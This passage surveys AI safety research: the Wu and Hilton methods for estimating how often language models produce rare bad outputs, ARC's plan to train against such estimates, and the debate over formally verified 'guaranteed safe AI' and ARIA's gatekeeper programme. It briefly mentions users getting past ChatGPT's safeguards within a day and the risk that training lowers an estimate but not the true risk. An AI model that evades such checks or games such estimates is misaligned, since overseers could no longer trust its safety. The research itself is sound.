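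Importance sampling makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the model produces this output exactly when the prompt contains a certain token, which appears in one prompt in a million. If we put that token in half the prompts, half of them produce the output. Prompts with the token are now 500,000 times as common as they should be, so we count each as 1/500,000 of an example, which gives the correct average of one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that make the rare output more likely. One version of their method treats each position in the prompt separately, while the other changes one token at a time and can find combinations of tokens that work together.

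Activation extrapolation records the network's internal values on ordinary prompts and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the target, without needing an example that does. The main version splits these values into two parts and assumes that the parts are independent. If the target requires an unusual value in each part, and each value occurs once in 10,000 prompts, the estimate is one in 100 million, even if the two never occurred together in the sample. Since any first part can be paired with any second part, 65,536 runs in effect provide 4.3 billion artificial combinations.

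This estimate assumes the two unusual values occur independently, so it is not a proof. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in 10,000, and the estimate is 10,000 times too low.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the formula penalises underestimating a danger more than overestimating it. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. The ranking was similar on the four kinds of prompts they had set aside until the methods were final.

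Despite this result, Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation for its possible use in training. Importance sampling depends on finding prompts that produce the bad output, so training against its estimate is essentially adversarial training. An extrapolated estimate can be above zero even when no search has found such a prompt, so training could still reduce it. They explained this idea but did not train a model with it.

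*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found problems with both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often fails to find any examples and gives an estimate of zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events because its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent. The paper proposes a new scoring rule and a method that breaks a rare event into stages, none of which involves a very rare event. For example, if one prompt in ten passes the first stage, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on through nine stages, the probability of the full event is one in a billion.

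The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still hopes to train against such estimates. Its plan, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is low enough. The estimator has to be robust, because training could otherwise lower the estimate without lowering the true probability. A certified bound avoids this problem because it never falls below the true worst case. One of ARC's working principles is that, for any network design, an estimate computed from the weights can match the accuracy of sampling. This principle is about the average over random networks, so it does not directly cover a trained network.

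Even a perfect estimate would apply only to one way of generating prompts. A probability of one in a billion is reassuring if prompts arrive at random, but much less so if an attacker can work out which prompt to type.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that advanced AI needs proofs or other quantitative guarantees, because testing can't provide enough confidence. They note that OpenAI evaluated one version of ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later helped cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

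The proposal combines a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof, and it can account for uncertainty about the world model. If the world model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 100 steps gives about 90 per cent confidence.

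The verifier can check each of the AI's outputs instead of analysing its weights. If an AI proposes a schedule for a power grid, for example, the verifier only has to prove that this schedule keeps every line within its limits. That is far easier than proving that the AI would never propose a bad schedule, but it provides less information for training, because each check covers one output rather than the worst case over all inputs.

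Andrew Dickson raised five objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, answered them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, engineers proved only that the code was free of certain internal faults. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and no proof covered the rest. Ammann agrees that any guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without specifying the exact temperature. If sensor readings depart from the model, the system can switch to a safer backup.

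Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he says, we would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann proposes testing only whether any of a virus's proteins could let it into a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a whole body. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds scathingly likens demanding biological proofs of this kind to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

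Dickson's related objection is that we have no prospect of measuring a person well enough to predict what an AI will do to them, since mapping about one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete measurements, and that a bound can allow for what we don't know. This is true in principle, but a bound that allows for too much proves nothing useful, as happens with loose bounds on neural networks. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology cautious enough to allow for that uncertainty.

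The fourth objection is that AI will not help enough until it is already dangerous. Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, and the machine-checked refutation of ETH shows that it has. His doubts were about writing the models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find surprising consequences of a draft specification, while people check the result. Stronger theorem provers help with this only indirectly, so progress in mathematics does not settle the disagreement.

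Finally, Dickson asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they are using over the internet. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that these work only if people can also trust the hardware.

Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, gave a more general answer in the discussion of Dickson's post. He argued that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. A critic replied that this helps to show that a program is secure, but not that it is harmless to everything else. Proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database would require a specification that describes every such database. Omohundro then explained that his aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks.

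The two sides disagree less about language models than they seem to. Ammann says the approach is not promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Ammann recommends it instead for power grids, supply chains and critical software.

The largest public programme based on these ideas has since moved further in that direction. Ammann, who directs the programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, sets out its current plans in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Timely international agreement now looks less likely, so the programme is concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has also moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools. Machine-checked proofs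 about software concern the code, not the weights of the network that wrote it. Where a neural network controls something physical, such as a power grid, the programme prefers to train a certificate alongside the network and check it with a small, trusted program. Its standard example of such a certificate is a Lyapunov function.
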